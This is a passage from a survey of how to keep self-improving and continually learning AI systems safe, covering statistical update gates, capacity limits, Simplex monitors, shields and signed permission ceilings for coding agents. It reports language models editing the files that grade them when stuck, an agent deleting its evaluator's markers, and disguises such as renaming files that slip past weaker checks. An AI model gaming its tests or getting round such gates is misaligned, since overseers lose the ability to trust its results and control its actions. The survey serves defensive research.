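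Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and give the whole series of tests a single error budget δ. Test number k may use only a share α_k of the budget, for example

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With a budget of 1%, the first test has an allowed error of 0.5%, the second 0.17% and the third 0.08%. The kth test gets a fraction 1/[k(k + 1)] of the budget, which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the allowed errors never add up to more than 1%. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 1% however many tests the system runs. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests do not have to be independent. Failed attempts also use up the budget, and a restart must not reset the count.

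Later tests need more evidence. Suppose each test task gives a difference in score between −1 and 1. Under a standard method, Hoeffding's bound, the company accepts the candidate if its average gain over n tasks exceeds √(2 ln(1/α) / n). With the 1% budget, an observed gain of 3 percentage points passes the first test with about 11,800 tasks and the hundredth with about 30,700. A company with only 200 tasks would need an observed gain of 23 points at the first test and 37 at the hundredth.

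Companies also like to check results as they arrive and stop early. With an ordinary test this raises the error rate, because a lucky streak may pass the threshold at some point. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task, where X is the candidate's gain on the task and λ is the fraction bet. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.2 and α = 5%, the target is 20 units, which takes 17 wins in a row if X = 1 for each win.

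In one of their experiments, a program repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical calculation. A gate that accepted any change with a better score on eight sample tasks accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate with an error budget accepted none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test at each step also accepted none, and it needed fewer evaluations than the gate with the error budget.

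In a simulation where the useful changes were small, the error budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken adoption from about 4% to about 0.15%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect. It also accepted only 0.32 useful updates per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test. Over 40 rounds, the budget added little safety and prevented most of the learning. It is easier to justify for a product that faces thousands of proposed updates, some of them from attackers.

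Wu and colleagues also ran two rounds of updates on a real image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh random draws and passed. The second scored 0.43 points higher during development, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it. In the current version of their paper, they no longer count several improvements from earlier experiments as certified, because the published bounds do not support them.

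An error budget can eventually stop a system from learning. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can draw on only a limited amount of new evidence, in a precise technical sense, the system will accept only a finite number of updates even if it runs forever. Their formula gives no useful estimate of when the updates would stop. A company can postpone the problem by collecting more test data over time, but it cannot start a new budget every year and still claim the original lifetime guarantee.

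These gates suit occasional releases better than constant note-taking. An assistant that writes dozens of notes a day cannot run 10,000 test tasks for each one. It could test the day's notes as a batch, but then a harmful note might get through because the others improved the average.

### When the learner overfits the gate

Test data become less useful when a system uses them repeatedly. Suppose a company tests 1,000 useless variations of a system on the same 200 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The best will score about 61% by luck alone. A gate that compares scores will accept it, and later proposals will build on whatever made it fit those tasks. This can happen without cheating, because each acceptance or rejection gives the learner information about the test.

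Wu and colleagues show that testing a candidate on a new random sample from the same collection of tasks gives a valid result for that collection, provided the candidate is fixed before the sample is drawn. The result does not show that the candidate is better on tasks outside the collection.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how much damage this does. Their agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, using two language models and three sets of reading and programming tasks. The gates had 200 tasks for testing updates, and the researchers held back another 300 to check which accepted updates had really helped. Their own gate, TRUST, uses a betting test and requires stronger evidence when a task has appeared in earlier tests. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and task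 set.

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Useful proposals accepted | Largest drop along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% | 4.96 points |
| PACE, a betting test with no budget across rounds | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
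| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 points |

Nearly half the updates that the simplest gate accepted did not help. It still finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, and beat it in two of the six combinations, because it also accepted many more of the useful proposals. A company that looked only at final scores might reasonably keep the simple gate. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three updates in total across all runs, which is unsurprising because an update tested on 200 tasks needs a large gain to be accepted.

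TRUST accepts more updates than the Statistical Gödel Machine because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts, while the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of accepting even one. In these experiments the permitted share was 30%, and an update counted as bad only if it caused a loss of at least 10 percentage points. The results were far better than the guarantee, but the guarantee would be too weak for a safety requirement. Small permitted losses can also add up over many updates, a problem that Jean Feng and colleagues described for medical software in 2021 and called "bio-creep".

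TRUST's correction for reused tasks depends on an assumed value for how much the reuse inflates scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data. In one of the six combinations, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement when they left the correction out. That share fell to zero at the strongest setting they tried.

An update can also change the tasks the system receives. For example, users may give harder requests to a better coding assistant. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a shrinking error budget with a correction for this kind of shift. The statistical methods are well established, but the paper does not prove that combining them is safe when the system being tested also proposes the updates.

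### How much a self-changing system can still learn

A different approach limits the range of systems that a series of updates can produce. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (previously titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from a finite amount of data.

Their answer uses capacity, a measure of how rich a set of functions the learner can choose from. For functions that answer yes or no, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the set contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. If a learner can fit every pattern, we cannot use a perfect fit to its data to predict how it will do on new cases.

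A learner could predict whether a developer will accept an edit by taking a single number x, such as the edit's length, and answering yes if a polynomial in x is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and crosses zero at most once. With it, the learner can produce all four patterns of answers on two points but cannot produce yes, no, yes on three, so its capacity is 2. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, which gives a capacity of d + 1.

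Now suppose the learner may raise the degree of its polynomial whenever this does not worsen its fit to the training data. Raising the degree never worsens the fit, because the polynomials of a higher degree include all those of a lower one, so the learner can keep raising it forever. With 150 training examples at different values of x, it can fit any labels, including random ones, once it reaches degree 149.

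The reachable family is the set of all functions the system could reach through any series of changes its acceptance rule permits. Wang and colleagues prove that the system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this family has finite capacity. This guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, however the data are distributed.

One direction of the proof starts from a reachable family with capacity K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family then has an error on m examples within about

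c √[(K + ln(1/δ)) / m]

of its true error, where c is a constant. This holds for all the functions at once, so it does not matter which changes the system made or in what order. If the system chooses the function with the lowest error on enough examples, its true error will be close to the lowest available.

For the other direction, suppose the capacity is infinite. Then for any number of examples m, there are 2m points on which the reachable functions can produce every pattern of answers. Let the true answers be random, and let the system train on m examples drawn from these points. At least half the points remain unseen, and the system can only guess their answers, so its expected error is at least one quarter. This holds for every m, so more examples do not help.

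The paper first stated the condition for each set of functions separately, but the revised proof applies it to the whole reachable family. The difference matters when, for example, each version of a system consists of one fixed polynomial but the system can switch to any polynomial of any degree. Each version then has a capacity of zero, because a single function gives only one answer at each point, but the reachable family has infinite capacity.

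### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two conditions. The gate accepts a new function only if

1. its error on separate validation data is lower than the old function's by at least 2ε + τ, and
2. it belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K(m).

Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any function in the family, and τ is a margin that the developer chooses. The rule uses 2ε because the old function's error and the new function's error could each be off by ε. Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. With probability at least 1 − δ_V − δ, where δ_V and δ are the permitted chances of a misleading validation or training set, the final function h_T also satisfies

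R(h_T) ≤ min R(h) + Õ(√[(K(m) + ln(1/δ)) / m]).

R is the true error, the minimum covers the functions available to the final version, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The rule allows unlimited reuse of the validation data, because ε already covers every function in the family. Developers must fix the family and the thresholds before they look at those data. The drawback is that the rule accepts a change only if it reduces the validation error by a large amount. If the constant c is 1, for example, a capacity of 6, 10,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of error give an ε of about 0.03, so a change must lower the validation error by 6 percentage points plus the margin.

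The rule also limits the number of updates. If the error starts at 30%, cannot go below 10% and must fall by at least 1 point each time, the gate can accept at most 20 updates. That limit is sensible for a single fixed task, but a lifelong learner is supposed to keep learning new tasks.

An early version of the paper reports two small simulations. In one, a model could raise the degree of its polynomial features up to 30, with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. Two-Gate accepted a few changes and then stopped, with a test error of 0.350, while a policy that kept adding capacity ended at 0.409. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so 0.350 is about the lowest error possible.

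The simulation provides less evidence about the capacity limit than it seems to. The limit was 31, which is the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If the researchers counted capacity this way, the limit never blocked a change, and the validation margin alone decided which changes were accepted. They also set the constant c to 0.10. With c = 1, their formula would give an ε of about 0.75, and a change would have to lower the error rate by twice that, or 1.5, which is impossible.

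In the other simulation, the set of functions stayed the same, and the only change the system could make was to train for longer. Stopping once the step sizes added up to a preset total kept the gap between training and test error small, while unlimited training left a larger gap.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the data come independently from one fixed distribution. Lifelong learners rarely meet this condition. New users arrive, software changes, and a system that chooses its own tasks changes its own data. A gate's test may correctly show that an update helps with last month's requests, even though the update would do harm with next month's. Wu and colleagues make the same point about error budgets, and add that giving each time period its own budget does not by itself solve the problem.

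Wang and colleagues also assume that training and validation data are independent and that the system changes only one part of its design at a time. Real agents change several parts together, and a small change to the network could combine with a new tool to increase capacity sharply. The gate must also be out of the system's reach, or at least every permitted change to it must keep the same limit. Otherwise the system could tamper with its own checks, as the coding agent did when it deleted its evaluator's markers.

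For large neural networks, the bound is too loose to be useful. Any network with a fixed number of weights has finite capacity, so the theorem's condition is easy to meet. The capacity of some standard networks is commonly estimated at roughly W ln W for W weights, which is about 160 billion for a network with 7 billion weights. With a million examples and c = 1, the bound on the difference between measured and true error is about 400, but no error rate can exceed 1.

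Networks of this size often do well on new data despite such calculations. Wang and colleagues reply that a single large model may do well, but risk accumulates when a system expands its capacity hundreds of times. This is plausible, but small polynomial models are weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a rough measure of capacity, such as the number of weights, the size of the stored text or the number of saved tools, and letting the limit on it grow with the square root of the amount of data. This may be useful engineering advice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

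### Why limited capacity does not mean limited danger

Even an exact capacity limit would not make a system harmless, because capacity describes how many different functions a learner could choose, while danger depends on what the chosen function does. A frozen model that writes excellent malware is dangerous even though its capacity is zero, since it is one fixed function. Capacity can also be infinite in a harmless system, such as a learner that can fit any pattern of edit lengths.

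Meeting the theorem's condition can even make a system more dangerous. The condition ensures that the system can learn reliably from data, including data about software exploits. Statistical gates have a similar limitation, because they certify only an improvement in the score the developer chose. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

A developer who wants to limit dangerous abilities therefore has to address them directly. One way is to withhold the relevant knowledge during pretraining. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no apparent loss of general ability. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about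 biological threats. The models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

That remaining gap is much larger for a lifelong learner. A frozen model can look up withheld facts, but it can take in only a limited amount in one session and then loses it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a system that learns in use could gradually acquire all of the missing material. For a product like Composer, which trains on billions of tokens in each cycle, 300 million tokens is not a large amount, although few of the tokens it trains on would concern any one dangerous subject. The essay adds that developers may want to withhold information about their safeguards and monitoring, which a system could also learn in use.

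Filtering still gives the developer a safer starting point and may shape the model's early habits. To preserve this benefit, the developer could turn off learning for certain conversations. The coding assistant could then help a security researcher without keeping anything from the session. This works only if the developer can recognise a conversation's subject from small pieces of information.

Developers can also limit the computing power available for learning. Each training step moves the weights by at most the step size times the largest possible gradient, so a cap on the sum of the step sizes limits how far the weights can move in total. The cap does not control what the system learns, and learning from a few hundred harmful examples may require only a small movement. It also has no effect on the notes and tools the system saves.

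Restricting which subjects a system may learn from is more targeted, but skills learned in one subject carry over to others, as Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics showed. A system that learns to repair security holes also learns how to find them.

The most direct limit is a capability threshold that the developer tests at each update. The developer chooses a set of dangerous tasks and a maximum success rate, and rejects any candidate that might exceed it. The developer should compare each candidate with this fixed maximum, not with the current version, so that many small increases cannot add up unnoticed. If the maximum is 1% and the developer spreads a 5% error budget over all the tests, the first test needs about 370 attempts without a success, and the hundredth needs about 1,220.

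That is a lot of testing when each task may take hours, so a product with frequent releases could run a quick version at each update and the full test less often. The candidate also needs to be tested with the memory it would have in use. The essay on continual learning points out that developers can invent a large memory for testing, but will find it hard to reproduce the chains of events that months of real work leave behind. A test may therefore miss an ability that appears only when the memory contains certain notes.

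A pass also applies only to the current candidate. To keep later versions open to correction, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers reserve part of the network, such as a share of its adapter, that ordinary training cannot use. A later section covers the separate problem of forecasting what many further updates will do.

A system may also cross the threshold by learning something useful. A coding assistant, for example, could fail the test because it got better at fixing security holes. Its developer can discard the update and lose the improvement, or accept the update and restrict how the assistant may use its new skill.

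## Fixing what the system may do while its skills grow

Developers have a strong reason to keep such an update and restrict the new skill, because learning after release can be worth a lot of money. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes how Lyft let the program that matches drivers with riders keep learning while in use, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue. The paper advises companies that do this to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

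A permission gate keeps the benefits of learning by splitting the system in two. The learned part generates possible actions, and a part that no update can alter controls which of them are carried out. Engineers have long used this idea in aircraft and robots. Computer security has used two related ideas since the 1970s. A reference monitor is a small program that checks every request for access, and least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs for its job.

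### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up the Simplex architecture as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that comes with no guarantee of safety
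- a safe controller, which is much simpler and may do no more than bring the machine to a halt
- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

The monitor has to identify the states from which the safe controller can still recover, and switch to that controller before the machine leaves them.

Consider a car that drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The safe controller only brakes, at 8 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop, which is 25 metres here. But the monitor checks the car only every half second, and the learned controller could accelerate between checks. At the engine's maximum of 3 m/s², the car would cover 10.4 metres in that time and reach 21.5 m/s, from which it needs another 28.9 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore take over whenever the gap is below about 39.3 metres.

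This calculation does not depend on the learned controller's weights. It assumes the worst that any controller could do with this engine, so the limit holds after any update, however bad. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as constraining the learned controller's "operational authority" rather than verifying the controller itself.

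The drawback is that the monitor sometimes takes over when the learned controller would have braked in time. In the braking example, checking ten times a second would lower the limit from 39.3 to 27.8 metres. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that how much the learned controller may do depends on how closely engineers can map the safe region. They widen the region by calculating it for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. Their mobile robot stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults.

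The monitor also has to be isolated from the learner. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and the monitor in separate virtual machines on the same chip, so that someone who breaks into the network's operating system does not gain control of the monitor. In their tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design to a controller that keeps learning on the real machine. The safe region is defined by sᵀPs ≤ 1, where s lists the machine's positions and speeds and the matrix P sets the region's shape. The value of sᵀPs is 0 at the region's centre and 1 at its edge. When it reaches a threshold somewhat below 1, a verified "teacher" takes control, steers the machine back towards the centre for a fixed time, and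 then returns control to the learner. The teacher also replaces the learner's unsafe actions in the stored training data with its own safe ones.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-legged robot. Their safety guarantee holds at every stage of learning, whether or not the learner improves, but only if the teacher's physical model is close enough to the real machine.

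### Shields that block single actions

A shield leaves the learner in control and removes only its unsafe options, unlike a Simplex monitor, which hands over control completely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield.

1. Engineers write the safety rule as a formula that a computer can check.
2. They write a rough model of the environment that includes every response it could make to an action.
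3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds all the states from which the system can obey the rule forever, however the environment responds.
4. In each state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

One example is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. It holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so a check that reacted only at 99 litres would be too late. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

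The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the learner to choose an action and then replace that action if it is unsafe. In a simulated driving test, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. These were small problems, and the game for the water tank had only 602 states.

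A learner can come to depend on its shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the replacement, training does not discourage the unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. Even if a lifelong learner trained this way for years, its good record under the shield would not be evidence that it could behave safely without one.

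### Limits on average cost

A constrained decision process treats safety as a budget. The learner looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d.

Here E means the expected value, r(t) is the reward at step t, and c(t) is the cost, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. The designer chooses the limit d.

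This is stricter than subtracting a penalty from the score, because no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the budget. But the budget applies to an average. If d allows 0.001 collisions per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day can have ten collisions every day and still meet the limit. A policy that drives perfectly on 999 trips and deliberately crashes on the thousandth also meets it.

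Developers usually train such a policy on the combined score r − λc, raising λ while the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. Early in training λ may be too small, and the learner then exceeds even the average limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any given time. In a lifelong learner, a later update can also erode the limit, just as ordinary training erodes refusals, because the limit exists only in the trained weights.

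### Shields that accept some risk

An ordinary shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to harm. In real traffic, such a shield would never let a car drive. Many newer shields therefore permit a small risk, but this weakens what they can guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual shield of this kind, which blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, does not limit the total risk. The paper also proves that no shield can always keep the total risk below a limit and still allow every safe policy.

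For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that destroys the robot. The permitted risk of destruction is 50%, so a robot that takes the dangerous exit in only one of the rooms stays within the limit. But a shield that permits both dangerous exits also permits a robot that always takes them and is certain to be destroyed. The shield therefore has to block one of the dangerous exits, and it will interfere with a robot that takes only that one and was within the limit.

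Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around this by making the agent declare how it divides its risk. The robot could assign a risk of 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%, and the shield would then enforce that plan.

The shield must also look far enough ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and 40.1% of its journeys were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe journeys. In another simulation, where the agent collected rewards near a dangerous gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the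 average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

Both Simplex and shielding rely on a description of the world that someone wrote in advance. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². With a gap of 40 metres, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. If that controller accelerates for half a second, the car is 29.6 metres from the obstacle and moving at 21.5 m/s. The monitor then switches to the safe controller, which brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s (54 km/h). Each part worked as its designers intended, but with the correct braking figure the monitor would have switched when the gap was 68.2 metres.

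This gap is part of the mathematics in Alshiekh and colleagues' method. The algorithm counts the game as won when the environment does something the model excludes, because the system only has to cope with environments that match the model. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the water tank could overflow without any error by the shield.

The alternative is to learn the model from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared two kinds of shield built this way. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. Shields that assumed the worst values within a confidence range met it, although each measurement used only 15 test runs. These cautious shields earned less reward until they had more data, and in one environment the researchers could not build a shield at all from the smallest samples.

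Brorholt and colleagues went further and rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes from the learner's own experience. At first the shield rated nearly every action as unsafe, which could have kept the learner from ever discovering that some were safe. The researchers therefore let the learner choose a random action on 5% of steps, whether or not the shield permitted it. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, the cautious shield also kept the learner on a mediocre early route because there was too little data on the alternatives to rate them as safe.

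Because a shield that learns is no longer fixed, an attacker who controls what the system observes could teach it that a dangerous action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same, but lifelong learning is most useful when the environment changes. For the most serious hazards, it seems safer to accept lower performance and use fixed worst-case figures that only the engineers can change.

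### A navy design for changing weights

Some tasks have no simple rule that a gate could check. For example, no short formula can confirm a network's report that an image shows a landing aircraft. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues worked on this problem at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, aiming to track activity on aircraft carrier decks (*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, 2023).

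Their design uses a group of small image classifiers and a "manager" that combines their answers according to several trust scores. Each classifier has an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserve set that changes rarely. The active weights replace the reserve set only if

1. a human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched this requirement off,
2. the new weights meet the safety and performance standards, and
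3. the current weights fail those standards, or perform worse than the new ones while a setting that favours performance is on.

A separate monitor checks the trust scores against the specification and uses a stored test set to look for forgetting. If it finds a problem, the monitor can alert the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

The researchers tested parts of this on rotated images of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was right every time at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. When the images changed slowly, retraining kept accuracy higher for longer, and the monitor raised an alarm when versions with little or no adaptation began to fail. When the images changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference.

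The design is less well supported than a braking rule. The monitor cannot measure accuracy on live images because they are unlabelled, so it relies on trust scores that merely correlated with accuracy in experiments. The retraining component can update the manager as well as the classifiers, so learning can also change part of the system that judges the answers. Goodman and colleagues left for later work the parts that would predict and certify future performance.

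### Governed individuation for software agents

A coding assistant acts through commands, file edits and messages, so a gate can't judge its actions by a physical measure such as braking distance and needs another method. *GURU* describes one approach, in which language-model agents make proposals, validated engineering programs serve as a reliable fallback, and a rules engine decides between them. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a more general gate for agents that learn in use.

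The operator, the company that runs the agent, first writes a file S that contains the agent's mandate, its red lines and the most authority it may have. The system then calculates H = h(S), where h is a cryptographic hash function. H is a short fingerprint of the file, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The system recalculates H at every start, so anyone can check that the limits have not changed. The agent's weights, memory and skills are not in the file and can change freely.

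The gate classifies actions by their effects, such as writing source code, reading a secret, using the network, changing a test or changing a policy. Qin and colleagues write x ⊑ y if every effect in x is also in y, so that x uses no authority that y lacks. Two actions are not comparable if each has an effect that the other lacks, as when one only reads a secret and the other only changes a test. The ceiling ℓ is the set of effects that the operator allows.

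For a proposed action π in situation σ, a fixed program A estimates which effects the action could have. The gate allows the action only if

A(π, σ) ⊑ ℓ.

If the coding assistant labels an edit "update value" but the edit would write to a test file, the gate classifies it as changing a test and refuses it.

The design depends on one rule: the learned parts may never write to the file S, the ceiling, the store of signatures or the gate's code. Under this rule, Qin and colleagues prove that over n checks

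P(some executed action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

- δ_A(n) is the chance that A misses a forbidden effect at least once.
- δ_impl is the chance that something gets past the gate through a bug.
- δ_hash is the chance that someone replaces the limits without changing the fingerprint.

The gate passes an action only if A places its effects within the ceiling. If an executed action's real effects fall outside the ceiling, then A was wrong, something bypassed the gate, or someone swapped the limits. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. Learning affects only which actions the agent proposes, so a false lesson can make the agent useless but cannot give it more authority.

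To widen the limits, the operator has to sign a message that contains the current fingerprint, the old and new limits, the reason, the time and a single-use number. The fingerprint then changes. An agent can tighten its own limits without a signature, but exchanging one permission for another counts as widening. The next section covers how to protect signing keys and stored versions.

### Why checking names fails

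Suppose the operator lets the coding assistant read a database password, which it needs for its work, and send data over the network, which it needs to fetch libraries. A gate that checks actions by name has both "read secret" and "network send" on its list of permitted actions. If the assistant then saves a skill that reads the password and sends it to a stranger's server, the gate permits both steps because each is on the list.

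Adding up the effects of the two steps does not solve the problem, because the operator has allowed both effects. What the operator has not allowed is the flow of secret data into the network. Qin and colleagues give this flow a switch of its own and require that

A(π₁; π₂) ⊒ A(π₁) ⊔ A(π₂) ⊔ I(π₁, π₂).

Here π₁; π₂ means action π₁ followed by π₂, ⊔ combines their effects, and I contains every interaction the two could produce. The combined skill now has an effect outside the ceiling, so the gate rejects it. Qin and colleagues prove that under this condition an agent can add any number of skills without exceeding its ceiling, if the gate checks each new combination.

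Listing the interactions correctly is hard in practice. Logging in to the database also sends the password over a network, so the gate has to allow that flow to one address and forbid it to all others. An agent with memory can also spread the steps over time, for example by copying the password into its notes on Monday and sending the notes to a support service on Friday. To catch this, the gate needs a label that stays attached when the notes are summarised, like the origin labels in Louck's defence against poisoned memories.

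### What the experiments found

Qin and colleagues gave two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, programs with a bug and a failing test. Without a gate, the models tried to change the files that graded them in 27% and 31% of runs. They rarely or never did this on tasks they could solve honestly. On each model's hardest task, after repeated messages that the test was still failing, they proposed a forbidden edit in 12 of 12 runs. None of these edits made the test pass.

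With the gate, the models carried out no forbidden edits. On one task that Qwen could solve, it found the proper fix in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found a proper fix with or without the gate.

The researchers describe the zero as a property of the construction, which is fair. The result is therefore weak evidence of the gate's quality, because the same classification of effects determines both what is blocked and what counts as a violation. In a separate, more informative test, they wrote 32 attempts to reach a forbidden effect, using eight disguises for each of four effects, and ran them against four versions of the check.

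| What the check examines | Forbidden attempts approved, of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The action's name or stated intention | 24 | 75% |
| Suspicious words in the action | 16 | 50% |
| The file that the stated path really leads to | 8 | 25% |
| The file that the program opens while running | 0 | 0% |

The third version missed two disguises. In one, the program wrote a harmless temporary file and then renamed it. In the other, a helper program selected the forbidden file only after the helper had started. The last version caught both because it monitored the program as it ran.

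The gate approved none of the 32 attacks, which is encouraging, but its designers wrote those attacks, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The running check also covers only files that the main process opens. Extending it to other processes and to compiled code requires an operating-system-level tracer.

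Qin and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from being refused. Each model wrote itself a general rule based on past refusals and was then tested on forbidden actions it had not seen before. Mistral's rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0%, Qwen's from 43% to 26% and Phi-3.5's from 55% to 43%. With only seven test tasks, none of these drops was statistically significant. The drops were as large or larger when the reasons for the refusals were scrambled, which suggests that the models had become more cautious in general and had not learned the operator's rule. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, took no forbidden actions in a related test, with or without a self-written rule.

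### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem leaves the whole problem to A, the program that judges effects. Engineers can build a good A for a fixed set of file operations. But no program can always determine in advance what arbitrary code will do, and Qin and colleagues say they do not solve this. An operator can restrict the agent to a few well-understood tools, but this makes the agent less useful. Monitoring the code as it runs avoids some of the difficulty, but refusing an action partway through can leave a job unfinished.

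Small error rates also accumulate, as they do at an update gate. With one miss in a million checks and 1,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 31%. Learning can make this worse. Qin and colleagues write that the problem no longer gets harder as the agent becomes more competent, but this holds only if A never errs. If A has a gap, a more skilled agent is more likely to find it, and a lifelong learner can remember which requests got through. Engineers therefore have to keep attacking and repairing the gate, using the strongest current version of the agent.

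A bug in the gate is present in every copy of the product. *GURU* reports that in nuclear control systems, software faults shared by identical copies are the main worry, and that the established defence is to run differently designed systems side by side. A company could protect its most dangerous permissions the same way, with two gates written by different teams.

Even a perfect gate permits harm through allowed actions. If the coding assistant cannot edit a failing test, it can still write source code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The gate of Qin and colleagues would classify this as an ordinary code fix. An assistant that may talk to users can, just by sending messages, give them bad medical advice or talk them into a foolish purchase. It could also persuade the operator to sign a wider mandate than is wise, and the signature would prove only that the operator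 agreed.

The same permission can also become more dangerous as skills grow. Permission to send email poses little risk when an agent writes clumsy messages, but much more once it has learned to manipulate people. Operators therefore need to review a learning agent's permissions regularly to maintain least privilege. They can start with the permissions for one task, let them expire when the task ends, and test the agent's skills before renewing them. If the agent crosses a capability threshold, the system can narrow the agent's permissions immediately, since tightening requires no signature.

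### Other permission systems for agents

The companion essay *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with existing ways of controlling agents. The table gives its account of where each existing method falls short when the agent keeps learning.

| Mechanism | What it provides | Weakness when the agent keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated credentials | Limited permissions that someone can revoke | New skills do not lead to a new review |
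| Signed software and attestation | Proof of which version the operator installed | The running system is no longer that version |
| Guardrails and shields | Fixed limits on behaviour | They keep no history and have no authorised way to change |
| Privilege engines | Approval before permissions widen | They track the current state but not a lasting identity |
| Containers | A barrier around a process | They cannot distinguish a harmful use of a permitted channel from a harmless one |

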